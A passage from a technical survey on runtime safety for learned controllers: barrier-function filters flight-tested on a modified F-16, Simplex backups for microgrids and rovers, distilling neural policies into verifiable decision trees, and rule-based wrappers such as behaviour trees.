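where $T$ is the length of the simulation. The state is safe if $h_I$ is at least 0. In the case of the car with a spare gap of 50 metres, a simulation that starts at 20 metres per second ends with the car at rest after 40 metres, so the state is safe. If the car starts at 25 metres per second, it overshoots the limit by 12.5 metres.

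This method simulates one path from one state, so it needs no grid and can handle Singletary and colleagues' eight-variable model of the jet. It also adapts easily when an obstacle moves or the model changes, because the computer uses the new values in its next simulation.

The safe set depends on the chosen manoeuvre, so a poor choice makes the filter intervene too early. Hobbs and colleagues add that the predictions become less reliable as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer. A computer also checks only a finite number of moments along the path and could miss a brief violation between them, though the researchers consider the approximation good enough for most purposes.

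Finding the smallest correction still takes a lot of computation, because the filter must calculate how $h_I$ responds to a small change in each of the eight variables. Singletary and colleagues avoid this calculation by blending.

### Blending two commands

A blended filter takes a weighted average of the requested command $u_{\text{des}}$ and the backup's command $u_b$:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{des}} + \lambda\, u_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

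Here $h$ is the safety margin from the simulated manoeuvre, and the designer chooses $\beta$. With $\beta = 2$, the backup's weight $\lambda$ is 0.14 at a margin of 1 and 0.82 at a margin of 0.1, and the backup has full control at a margin of 0. Suppose the pilot commands a roll towards a forbidden area at 30 degrees per second, while the backup commands a roll away from it at 10. The aircraft rolls towards the area at about 25 degrees per second when the margin is 1, and away from it at about 3 when the margin is 0.1.

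The safety proof relies on using only the backup command at the edge of the safe set, where that command keeps the machine inside by construction. Unlike making the smallest correction, blending can alter a command that was already safe, because the weight depends on the machine's state and not on what the pilot requests. A larger $\beta$ reduces this interference but makes the backup take over more abruptly.

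### Flight tests on a modified F-16

Singletary and colleagues tested the blended filter in September 2024 on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 fighter modified to test advanced control software. Working with the US Air Force Test Pilot School, they completed 14 test points in five flights and published the results in March 2026. As far as they know, nobody had previously flown a filter based on control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. An AI pilot can fly VISTA, but in these tests the filter supervised a human pilot who had been told to try to break the limits.

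The filter could change the roll rate and the *load factor*, the g-force the pilot feels. Its backup manoeuvre was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which takes the aircraft away from a forbidden area without bringing it closer to a floor or ceiling.

In the altitude test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then dive through the floor, but the filter prevented both. The backup's weight stayed below 1, so the pilot always had some control. In another test, the pilot flew straight at a *geofence*, a virtual wall around forbidden airspace. The filter banked the aircraft until it flew parallel to the fence. The pilot then spent about 25 seconds trying to roll into the fence, but the filter, with the backup's weight close to 1, held the aircraft on course.

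The hardest tests combined the fence, an altitude floor and a limit of 4 g. In one, the filter banked the jet to 75 degrees to keep it out of the forbidden area. A level turn at that angle requires 1/cos 75°, or 3.9 g, just within the limit. The longest test lasted ten minutes and included several attempts to break the limits. The aircraft never crossed the fence or the floor.

When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the filter capped the commanded load factor at 4 g, but the measured load factor exceeded the cap by a fraction of a g. The model assumes that the aircraft approaches the commanded load factor smoothly and never overshoots it, but the real actuators behave in a more complicated way. Singletary and colleagues suggest either setting the cap a little lower or using a better actuator model. The excess was probably harmless in an aircraft that can turn at nearly 9 g, but it would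 matter much more if the limit were the load at which a wing breaks.

The filter also began to intervene well before the aircraft reached the altitude floor, taking control from the pilot earlier than necessary. When the pilot kept pushing down near the floor, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down for part of the test because the weight $\lambda$ kept fluctuating, which swung the command between the pilot's push and the backup's resistance. Giving the backup more control near the floor would reduce the oscillation, but Singletary and colleagues chose to leave the pilot adequate authority there. A gentler filter would suit a pilot who may have a good reason for flying low, but I expect most designers would choose differently for an uncrewed aircraft.

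Some tests also caused rapid losses of airspeed, which the filter could not prevent because its model leaves out changes in speed and none of its limits covered them.

These flights are good evidence that the method works on a real aircraft, but they don't establish how often it would fail. Even if the 14 test points were a random sample of the situations a pilot might meet, 14 successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 19%. The flights also don't show how well the filter would work with an AI pilot. The proof covers an AI pilot whose commands don't jump abruptly as the state changes, and a human trying to break the limits is a demanding test. But a neural network may change its commands faster than a human can move a stick, which would make errors in the simplified actuator model matter more.

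### A neural network in charge of a microgrid

Researchers have tested Simplex with neural networks mostly in simulation. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) applied it to a microgrid, a small power network that can run on its own. Theirs had solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The controller had to keep the voltage from the solar panels' inverter within 3% of 480 volts. The backup was a *droop controller*, a standard device in power systems. The team used a barrier function to prove that this backup keeps the voltage safe.

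The same barrier function determines when to switch. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the decision module estimates what the function's value will be one period later if the neural network's command goes ahead, and subtracts the largest possible error in that estimate. The backup takes over if the result is 0 or less, or if the state is so close to its permitted bounds that the error calculation might not hold. Evaluating this formula takes far less computing than working out every state the network could reach.

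In the simplest of three configurations, the neural network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 milliseconds for the droop controller, and then kept it about four times closer to the target. The network never triggered a switch in these runs. To test whether the decision module switches too early, the team replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. The module switched at 492.1 volts on average, about three control periods before the voltage would have passed the limit of 494.4 volts.

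The team also searched from 100,000 starting states for inputs that would mislead the network, and found eight for the first configuration, six for the second and five for the third. All of them led to unsafe voltages when the network ran alone, but none did with the backup in place. Ordinary testing could easily miss failures this rare, which is a good reason to have a backup even when the learned controller performs well.

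These experiments ran on RTDS, a detailed simulator that the power industry uses. The proof assumed that the mathematical model was exact, but the model's voltages differed from the simulator's by 0.04% to 0.12% on average. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2025) presents a method that needs only an approximate model with a known bound on the error. The method also handles systems that change between modes, such as a battery that switches from charging to discharging.

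### Retraining while the backup drives

The neural network can keep improving while the backup controller is in charge. In Phan and colleagues' design, the network continues to propose commands, but the machine doesn't carry them out. A simulation predicts what each command would have done, and a training program uses the results to improve the network.

The rover made 10,000 trips under this arrangement, and the backup intervened on 456 of them. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without its backup from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 runs and reached its target in 865. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 runs and reached its target in 970. The network improved more from about 71,000 retraining updates than from 3 million extra steps of ordinary training, probably because the updates concentrated on the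 situations in which it had gone wrong.

They also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its backup can only turn off the pump and can't remove insulin once it has been given, so the decision module has to predict the effect of a dose before allowing it. The team deliberately undertrained the network, and it proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs. After only 61 updates, it no longer proposed such a dose in any run.

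The way training handles unrecoverable commands can affect whether the finished network still proposes them. Phan and colleagues compared two methods on a pendulum-balancing task. When they replaced each unrecoverable command with the backup's command and trained the network on the replacement, the finished network proposed unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs, but it proposed none when they penalized the network's own command and ended the run safely. This seems to conflict with Könighofer and colleagues' advice to credit the action that the machine carried out, perhaps because they expect the shield to stay on, whereas this test measured how the network behaves without help. A designer who wants the backup to intervene only rarely therefore has reason to penalize the network's original command.

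### Checking the backup during operation

Simplex normally requires a proof that the backup controller is safe, which can be very hard to obtain for a complicated machine. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks during operation. The advanced controller proposes one command, and the backup controller adds further commands intended to bring the machine to a state where it will stay safe. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the sequence is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed.

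If the machine starts with a checked plan, it therefore always has one to fall back on. The proof depends on the decision module and its model of the machine, so neither controller has to be correct. A bad backup controller only makes the machine follow old plans more often.

Mehmood and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated F-16s that start around a circle and each head for the opposite side. The backup used neural networks from the ACAS Xu research prototype, which was designed for two aircraft. The table compares these networks alone with the checked version, which had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

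| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but sent the aircraft on long detours. The checked version let them fly much straighter because it overruled a plan only when that plan would have broken the 1,500-foot limit. With 15 aircraft, the system had 240 state variables, far too many for a grid. The aircraft ended up circling as if on a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to.

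These simulations assumed that every aircraft behaves exactly as the model predicts. When the model includes uncertainty, the decision module has to use reachability analysis, which took about 2 milliseconds for seven simple robots. The analysis is harder for aircraft because their equations are nonlinear. Even simulation without uncertainty could be too slow. On a laptop, it ran 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so simulating 30 seconds of flight for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 8 seconds. The controllers make a new decision every 2 seconds. Running the simulations in parallel would solve that problem, but each check would still need accurate information about all 15 aircraft.

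## Copying a learned policy into a decision tree or program

Shields and filters leave the neural network in place and restrict its commands. An engineer can instead distil the network, called the *teacher*, into a simpler policy, such as a decision tree, and then read the copy or prove it safe. Copying a teacher is often easier than training a tree by trial and error. In Bastani and colleagues' tests on cart-pole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, a three-node tree copied from a network scored the full 200 points. An older method that trained trees directly reached only 104 after 200,000 attempts.

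### Plain imitation, DAgger and VIPER

The simplest method is to run the learned policy, record its action in every state it visits, and fit a decision tree to these state-action pairs. The standard fitting algorithm, CART, repeatedly adds the yes/no test that best separates the different actions.

Suppose the braking car's teacher drives as fast as the safe set allows. It aims for speed 3 when the gap is at least 7, speed 2 when it is at least 4, speed 1 when it is at least 2, and otherwise 0, and it changes speed by one step at a time. A designer records a single drive that starts at a gap of 10 and speed 3:

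| Gap | 10 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target speed | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The target speed is 3 at a gap of 7 and 2 at a gap of 4. A tree that splits on the gap and puts each threshold halfway between neighbouring examples switches between these speeds at 5.5, so it permits speed 3 from a gap of 6 instead of 7. Its other thresholds are correct, and it reproduces the recorded drive perfectly.

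But if the car starts at a gap of 12 and speed 3, it crashes. It holds its speed at gaps of 12, 9 and 6, although the teacher would have braked at 6, and by a gap of 3 it is too close to stop.

Fidelity, the share of states in which the copy picks the same action as the teacher, is a poor indicator of this because it counts a disagreement that delays the car by a second the same as one that causes a crash. The two policies act differently only at a gap of 6 with speed 2 or 3, because a slower car can't reach speed 3 in one step. The tree therefore agrees with the teacher in 42 of the 44 safe states (95.5%), but it crashes from 10 of those 44. A tree that always brakes agrees with the teacher in only 7 states (16%) and never crashes.

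A good teacher rarely gets into trouble, so its drives contain few examples of how to recover. After a mistake, the copy reaches states missing from its examples, where it is likely to make more mistakes. For instance, the teacher never reaches a gap of 3 at speed 3.

DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, collects examples from the states that the copy visits. The current tree controls the system, and the teacher labels each state with the action it would have taken. The designer adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains a new tree and repeats the process. For the car, one drive from a gap of 12 provides the missing example, a target speed of 2 at a gap of 6. Retraining then moves the threshold to 6.5, which makes the tree correct. If every drive began at a gap of 10, however, DAgger would never find the error, because the faulty tree drives exactly like the teacher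 from there.

VIPER, the method that Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018, also takes into account how much a mistake would cost. Many reinforcement learning programs estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward the machine can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the teacher's policy afterwards. If $V(s)$ is the value of following the teacher from the start, VIPER gives each state the weight

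$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the loss from taking the worst available action. Suppose the braking car loses 1 point for each step until it parks and 100 points for a crash. Three of its states then have these weights:

- At a gap of 12 and speed 3, the weight is 0, because the car needs six steps to park whether it brakes or holds its speed.
- At a gap of 7 and speed 3, the weight is 1, because braking too early costs one extra step.
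- At a gap of 6 and speed 3, the weight is 99, because holding speed leads to a crash.

VIPER follows the same loop as DAgger, but before fitting each tree it draws a random sample of the examples, with probabilities proportional to their weights. After a set number of rounds it keeps the tree that performed best. The weights direct the tree's limited number of tests to the states where a mistake loses a lot of reward. But the weights depend on how the reward is set. If the penalty for a crash were only 2 points, the weight at a gap of 6 would be 1, the same as the weight at a gap of 7, where the mistake is braking too early.

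Weighting can make trees much smaller. Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER and DAgger on the Atari game Pong, using the positions and motion of the ball and paddle instead of the screen image. Both produced trees with perfect scores, but VIPER's had 769 nodes and DAgger's had 7,967. They also constructed a decision problem in which the copy with higher fidelity performs worse. It matches the teacher almost everywhere but earns no reward, while a copy that disagrees with the teacher in a substantial share of states earns nearly the full reward.

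### Trees, formulas and programs

An ordinary decision tree tests one quantity at a time, which makes each test easy to read. But if the right action depends on a combination of quantities, such as whether the gap is more than twice the speed, the tree has to approximate a diagonal boundary with many single-quantity tests. An *oblique* tree can test the combination directly. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) note in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* that this makes trees shallower but harder for people to read.

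Rules that test one variable at a time approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase, which can take many rules when there are many variables. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, proves that with $B$ threshold intervals per variable, such rules can approximate a network with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/B$. But with $d$ variables, a diagonal boundary can require a number of rules proportional to $B^{d-1}$. With four variables, making the intervals ten times finer therefore cuts the error bound to a tenth but can multiply the number of rules by a thousand.

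Deproost and colleagues use linear formulas instead. They divide the possible states into regions, each with a central point and a formula that calculates the action. The machine applies the formula whose central point is nearest to the current state. Training starts with one region and adds new ones where the teacher's $Q$ function gives the formula's actions the lowest values. A low value may only mean that the state is bad whatever the machine does, so it might be better to compare it with the value of the teacher's own action, as VIPER does. Each formula is simple, but a reader has to compare distances to find out which one applies.

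Gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, can also train a tree directly. It needs outputs that change smoothly, but a yes/no test's output jumps. A *soft* tree therefore replaces each test with a probability, such as 70% yes and 30% no, and the designer rounds these to yes or no after training. Paleja, Niu and colleagues, in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control*, round during training instead. Their tree acts on definite yes/no answers, while the training program calculates its adjustments as if they were probabilities. The leaves can contain fixed actions or short formulas. The table gives average rewards on a simulated spacecraft landing and two driving tasks.

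| Policy | Lunar Lander | Lane keeping | Multi-lane ring road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree from plain imitation | −286 | −359 | 503 |
| Tree from DAgger | 185 | 395 | 1,249 |
| Tree trained directly, fixed actions | 192 | 374 | 1,272 |
| Tree trained directly, two-variable formulas | 258 | 459 | 1,280 |
| Soft tree with formulas | 289 | 470 | 1,244 |
| The same soft tree, rounded after training | −127 | −39,826 | 640 |
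| Largest neural network | 299 | 478 | 1,012 |

Rounding after training ruined the soft trees, and plain imitation did far worse than DAgger even though its trees had up to 256 leaves and DAgger's had at most 32. The trees trained directly with formulas came fairly close to the largest network on the first two tasks and beat it on the ring road. But the largest network probably trained badly on the ring road, since a smaller one scored 1,240 there.

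Another option is to search for the best small tree without a teacher. *In Search of Trees*, by Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, does this with only a simulator, and guarantees that no other tree of the chosen size and set of thresholds reaches the goal faster. The number of candidate trees grows exponentially with the number of tests. The braking car has 14 useful tests (11 on the gap and 3 on the speed) and 4 target speeds, so a tree with three tests in a fixed arrangement has $14^3 \times 4^4$ versions, or about 700,000, while one with seven tests has about 7 × 10¹².

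Demirović and colleagues' algorithm saves time by skipping thresholds that can't change the machine's path. On a drive that starts with a gap of 10, the braking car is never at a gap of 5 or 6, so thresholds of 5, 6 and 7 for speed 3 all produce the same drive. The algorithm would try 5 and skip the other two. The resulting tree would be optimal for that starting state, but the car would crash from others, so the designer has to include every starting state that matters.

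The copy can also be a program, like Verma and colleagues' racing controllers. Garrido-Merchán converts networks into Prolog, a language of logical rules in which the computer carries out the first rule that applies. A rule can refer to objects as well as coordinates, as in "move along the shortest path to the goal". In a task where an agent must fetch a key and open a door, nine rules learned on an 8 × 8 grid also worked on 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 grids, with scores close to the network's. Decision trees that tested grid coordinates scored zero on the new sizes. However, the nine rules rely on a separate path-finding routine, which an assessor would also have to check.

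The rules scored lower than both CART and VIPER trees in all 15 runs on cart-pole, where the state is four numbers and there are no objects for the rules to refer to. The best form for a copy therefore depends on the task.

### Proving a distilled tree correct

The first proofs about distilled trees involved very small examples. Bastani and colleagues used a toy version of Pong in which a paddle at the bottom of a box has to keep a bouncing ball inside. Five numbers describe the state, two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. VIPER copied a network into a 31-node tree, and the network and the tree both played perfectly in tests of 250 steps.

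The tree chooses one action in each region of states, and the ball moves in straight lines between bounces, so linear formulas describe every step. The researchers only had to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the box always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies from its new position. They used Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, to search for a counterexample.

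Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues could fix this either by adding a test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in the states where the paddle failed, or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either change, Z3 proved that the tree never loses. Each check took just under five seconds. The first fix also shows a practical advantage of trees over neural networks, since nobody can correct one region of a network by adding a line.

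In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) applied the approach to teams of simulated drones that exchange messages while searching a 20 × 20 grid for three targets. They copied each drone's network into a tree. The trees reached 97.9% fidelity with hand-designed inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target, but only 78.2% with raw sensor readings. At a depth of 15 tests, each tree had about 1,800 internal nodes.

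Farooq and Iqbal then used PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in a model, to check 18 requirements. A team of five drones met 16 of them, including all five safety requirements. The calculated probability of a collision was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. The check took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven.

This result is weaker than the toy Pong proof. PRISM could not handle a full team at once, so Farooq and Iqbal checked each pair of drones and added up the collision probabilities. They modelled the other drones' behaviour with statistics from 1,000 simulated runs. They estimate that this could make each pair's result wrong by up to 0.08 percentage points. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so the total error could reach 1.68 points, which would raise the collision probability from 0.41% to about 2.1%. Farooq and Iqbal mistakenly write that the total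 would still be well below 1%. The true figure for the trees is probably acceptable, since simulation gave 0.38%, but the calculation doesn't prove it.

### Making a large tree smaller

A person can't take in 1,800 tests, so Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract the 8 to 15 nodes that lead to the collision-prone leaves. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) instead shrink the whole tree. Their program counts how often the policy uses each node, removes the least-used nodes in batches, and measures the reward after each batch. If the reward falls too far, the program restores the batch and tries removing each half separately. It stops when it can't remove any more nodes.

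For a simulated lunar lander, pruning a decision tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 lowered the average reward from 237 to 206. A 116-leaf version scored 138, but rewards varied so much between runs that small differences mean little. On harder tasks, much of the loss came before pruning began. A network controlling a simulated running robot scored 8,898, and the unpruned tree copied from it scored 5,023. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that the number of leaves is only a rough measure of readability, and they did not test whether people understood the trees.

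They also found that some rarely used nodes are crucial to the reward. This matters even more for safety, because an emergency branch may go unused in every test run, so removing it appears harmless. An engineer who prunes a verified tree should therefore repeat the proof, which is quick if the tree is small.

### Whether the proof applies to the network

A proof about the tree applies to the machine only if the tree controls it. Suppose the braking car's network is the policy that permits speed 3 from a gap of 6, its copy is the correct tree, and the network stays in control. The proof that the tree is safe would be valid and the fidelity would be 95.5%, but the car would still crash from a gap of 12.

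The copy can also have faults that the original lacks. In toy Pong, the tree failed from a starting position that the network could handle, but Bastani and colleagues point out that they had no way of knowing whether the network would fail from others.

High fidelity could in principle connect the two. Farooq and Iqbal prove that if a tree fails with probability $\hat p$, and disagrees with the network in a share $\varepsilon$ of states, then over $H$ steps the network's probability of failure is at most

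$$p \le \hat p + H\varepsilon$$

because each step gives the network another chance to act differently. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the added term is 4.2, which is useless as a limit on a probability. To prove a collision risk below 1% for their networks, they would need no more than about one disagreement in 28,600 decisions.

They therefore simulated the original networks for 10,000 runs and found a collision rate of 0.2%, close to the 0.3% they had calculated for the trees. The rates are close partly because only 7% of the disagreements occurred when drones were near each other. The simulation is decent evidence about the networks, but the researchers could have run it without copying the networks into trees.

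Garrido-Merchán bounds the total reward lost by adding up the reward lost at each disagreement, weighted by how often the teacher visits the state where it occurs. On a task with 16,944 reachable states, this bound was typically about 13,700 times tighter than one based on the disagreement rate alone. However, it applies to average reward and ignores states that the teacher never visits. It also requires a complete model that lists every state, and an engineer with a model that small could check the network directly in each one.

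### Using the copy as a guard

A proof about the copy becomes useful again if the copy can overrule the network. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, distil a network into a short program, prove the program safe and use it as the backup controller in a Simplex-style design. For a pendulum that must stay upright, one of their programs is a single formula:

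$$a = -12.05\,\eta - 5.87\,\omega$$

Here $\eta$ is the pendulum's angle, $\omega$ is how fast the angle changes, and $a$ is the control action. If the pendulum leans to the right and is still falling that way, the action is a strong push to the left.

The method finds the two coefficients by making small random changes to them and moving in the direction that makes the program act more like the network, with a large penalty for entering unsafe states. A solver then looks for a barrier function that proves the program safe. If the solver can't find one, the method tries again with a smaller set of starting states. After each success, it picks a starting state that no proof covers yet and finds another formula for the states around it. The finished program is a list of formulas, each with a condition that determines when to use it. In theory, the procedure may never finish, but it succeeded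 on all 15 control tasks that Zhu and colleagues tried.

Whenever the network's command would take the machine out of the region covered by the proof, the program's command replaces it. The table shows results from 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps for five of the tasks. Settling time is the average number of steps the machine needs to reach a steady state.

| Task | Failures, network alone | Interventions by the program | Settling time, guarded network | Settling time, program alone |
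|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 44 | 59 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 146 | 514 |
| Eight-car convoy | 40 | 1,080 | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 694 | 1,135 |

The guarded networks had no failures and settled faster than the programs did alone, which is the reason for keeping the network. The oscillator's network was so unreliable that the guard intervened in about 2% of all decisions and added 21% to the running time. On the other 14 tasks, the guard added less than 10%.

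A guard is also easier to replace than a network. When Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kilograms heavier, the network controlling it failed 77 times. Without retraining the network, they computed a new guard in under ten minutes, and the new guard prevented the failures by intervening 8,748 times. The proofs model the machine's motion in steps of a hundredth of a second, so they don't cover what happens between steps.

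*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) presents simpler guards than those of Zhu and colleagues, which must evaluate long polynomials at every step. Zhu and colleagues' polynomial for a quadcopter has 15 terms. The simpler guard for the same kind of quadcopter calculates a safe command, $K = -0.48\eta - 1.29\omega$, and uses it whenever the network's command differs from $K$ by more than 0.59. Across eight control systems, the simpler guards corrected every unsafe command in tests. Zhu and colleagues' guards added 2.2 times as much running time, used 3.9 times as much memory and intervened 1.5 times as often.

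The simpler guard has a weaker guarantee. The proof covers only the formula for $K$, and only on a linear approximation of the machine. An optimization program chose the threshold of 0.59 by trying to minimize both violations and unnecessary interventions. However, a command close to a safe one is not always safe. For example, at a gap of 12 and speed 3, the braking car can safely hold its speed or brake. At a gap of 6 and the same speed, the two commands are just as close together, but holding speed causes a crash. No single threshold can block the dangerous command without also blocking the harmless one. Zhu and colleagues' guard avoids this problem because it checks the state that a command leads to.

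## Placing learned components inside human-written rules

Zhu and colleagues compute their guards by copying the network, but engineers can also write the rules around a network themselves. The network stays in the machine, and a readable structure determines when it runs, what goal it receives and which of its commands the machine carries out. This is an interpretable wrapper in the strict sense. Designers derive a shield from a model, but people who know the machine usually write a wrapper's rules, so those rules cover only what these people thought of.

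### A behaviour tree with a neural network at one leaf

Many wrappers are *behaviour trees*, which game developers invented and roboticists later adopted. A behaviour tree is a branching plan that checks conditions in a fixed order and runs the first applicable action. In the standard form, which *CABTO* (2026) summarizes, the computer goes through the tree from its root at regular intervals. Each leaf tests a condition or performs an action, then reports success, failure or "running". A *sequence* node moves on to its next branch only if the previous one succeeded, and a *fallback* node only if it failed.

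Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, start with a machine that already has a reliable hand-written controller and add a network that may do the job better. Adapted to the braking car, their tree works like this at every step:

1. If accelerating now would take the car out of its safe set, a safety controller brakes.
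2. Otherwise, for the first 20 steps, the neural network chooses the action.
3. After 20 steps, the hand-written controller takes over and parks the car.

The first check lets the network drive only when the gap to the obstacle is at least 2 cells at speed 0, 4 at speed 1, and 7 at speeds 2 and 3. A badly trained network might always accelerate. Starting from a gap of 12 at speed 2, it would bring the car to a gap of 6 at speed 3 in two steps. The safety controller would then brake until the car stopped at a gap of 3. The network would keep starting the car and the safety controller would keep stopping it until it was parked one cell from the obstacle, nine steps after the start.

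The tree has a time limit because a network that never moves the car would also be safe but would never park. The hand-written controller can park from any safe state in at most 7 steps if it drives as fast as the safe set allows. The first check can allow the whole safe set while this controller drives, because the controller keeps the car inside that set. The car therefore parks within 27 steps whatever the network does.

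### What the proof requires

Sprague and Ögren prove the same result for machines with continuous states, under these conditions:

- From every state that isn't already unsafe, the safety controller can bring the machine to a handover region in a limited time without passing through an unsafe state.
- The hand-written controller reaches the goal from anywhere in that region in a limited time, without leaving the region on the way.
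- The running cost, such as elapsed time, is certain to pass its limit within a time $T$ if the machine hasn't reached the goal, and it then stays above the limit.

If the safety controller takes at most time $\tau_S$ and the hand-written controller at most $\tau_H$, the machine provably reaches its goal safely within $T + \tau_S + \tau_H$, whatever network is used.

The handover region prevents the controllers from working against each other. Suppose a cautious designer makes the car's safety controller brake at every gap below 3. A car that stops at a gap of 2 will then stay there forever, because the hand-written controller, which could park it in two steps, never runs.

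A suitable region can be hard to find, so Sprague and Ögren also prove a version with two regions. The network may move the machine anywhere in a large region. If the machine leaves it, the safety controller returns it to a small region from which the hand-written controller works. The proof seems not to cover one case. Time may run out while the machine is in a part of the large region from which the hand-written controller doesn't work, and that controller might then repeat the same motions indefinitely without triggering the safety controller.

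Their own example avoids this problem because its hand-written controller works from every state. A cart has to swing a hanging pole upright without running off its track. In the worst case, the network accelerates at full power from the centre. Halfway to the end of the track, the cart is moving so fast that full braking only just stops it at the end. The network is therefore allowed to use only the middle half of the track, while the hand-written controller is allowed to use all of it.

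### Rules that choose the manoeuvre

A rule layer can also set the goal for a lower-level controller. Delgrange and colleagues computed such a layer for their warehouse robot. In *A Rule-Based Behaviour Planner for Autonomous Driving*, Bouchard, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2024) built theirs from expert decisions and tested it on a real car. Their rule engine uses the planned route and the perceived scene to pick one of seven manoeuvres, ranging from driving at the speed limit to an emergency stop. Other software then computes the path, steering and braking.

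In the worked example, a car approaches an intersection at 35 kilometres per hour while a pedestrian is on the crosswalk. One rule calls for driving at the speed limit of 50, another for stopping at the end of the lane because of the pedestrian, and a third for stopping at the stop line. The engine keeps the most conservative manoeuvre, which is stopping. A second set of rules then chooses the stop line over the end of the lane.

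Experts labelled 683 scenes with the correct behaviour, and a program added conditions to the rules until they matched every label. This produced 330 rules for choosing manoeuvres and 16 for settling the details. The car then drove 110 kilometres on busy public roads. The rule engine made up to 300 decisions per second, while most of the car's other software ran at about 10 cycles per second.

A safety driver intervened 58 times, about once every 1.9 kilometres. Bouchard and colleagues put the car's autonomy at about 98%, similar to a well-known deep-learning system, but they acknowledge that the comparison isn't rigorous because the two systems had different tasks and driving conditions. The figure also makes the driving sound better than it was, because the metric, taken from the deep-learning work, counts each intervention as only six seconds of lost autonomy. A car that needs help every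 five and a half minutes still scores 98%.

The test is good evidence that readable rules can be fast enough for city driving. It doesn't show how well the rules would work above a learned controller, because Bouchard and colleagues don't describe the path-planning software as learned. A learned controller might overshoot the stop line it was given, and these rules couldn't prevent that.

### Logic rules in a search

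Patrikar (2025), in *Rethinking the Safety Case for Risk-Aware Social Embodied Intelligence*, combines rules with a policy that imitates pilots at a small airport without a control tower. Pilots there should follow a rectangular pattern before landing, with a "downwind" leg, a "base" leg and a final approach. In signal temporal logic, this becomes

$$\Diamond\big(\text{downwind} \wedge \Diamond(\text{base} \wedge \Diamond\Box\,\text{final})\big)$$

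The policy learned from 111 days of transponder data, which includes many flights that deviate from the pattern. To correct for this, a search program simulates sequences of manoeuvres and prefers those with the highest score:

$$U = Q + c_1 P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n} + c_2 H$$

$Q$ is the estimated value of a manoeuvre, $P$ is the probability that the learned policy would choose it, and $H$ measures how well the simulated flight satisfies the formula. $N$ is the number of times the program has visited the state, and $n$ is the number of times it has tried the manoeuvre there, so the middle term is larger for manoeuvres it has rarely tried. In simulation, adding the formula improved rule compliance for both learned policies that Patrikar tested.

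The formula only influences the search, though. Suppose one manoeuvre breaks the rule, with $Q = 0.8$ and $H = -0.2$, another follows it, with $Q = 0.3$ and $H = 0.4$, and the middle terms are equal. The manoeuvre that follows the rule scores higher when $c_2 = 1$ (0.7 to 0.6), but the one that breaks it scores higher when $c_2 = 0.5$ (0.7 to 0.5).

*Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2023) uses rules to find or block a planner's strange decisions. The planner chooses actions by running thousands of random simulations, which makes it as hard to interpret as a trained network. In one task, it sets a robot's speed when the amount of clutter on the path ahead is uncertain. An expert writes a rule that permits full speed if the path is probably clear or very unlikely to be cluttered, but never if the collision risk is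 5% or more. The expert leaves the exact probability thresholds blank, and a solver chooses values that match as many of the planner's past decisions as possible. The resulting rule permits full speed if the probability of a clear path is at least 91.0% or that of a cluttered one is at most 1.1%.

Of 3,500 decisions, 33 broke this rule. The program flagged only the four that were furthest from satisfying it, few enough for an expert to review easily. In two of the four, the robot had driven at full speed with almost no information about the path.

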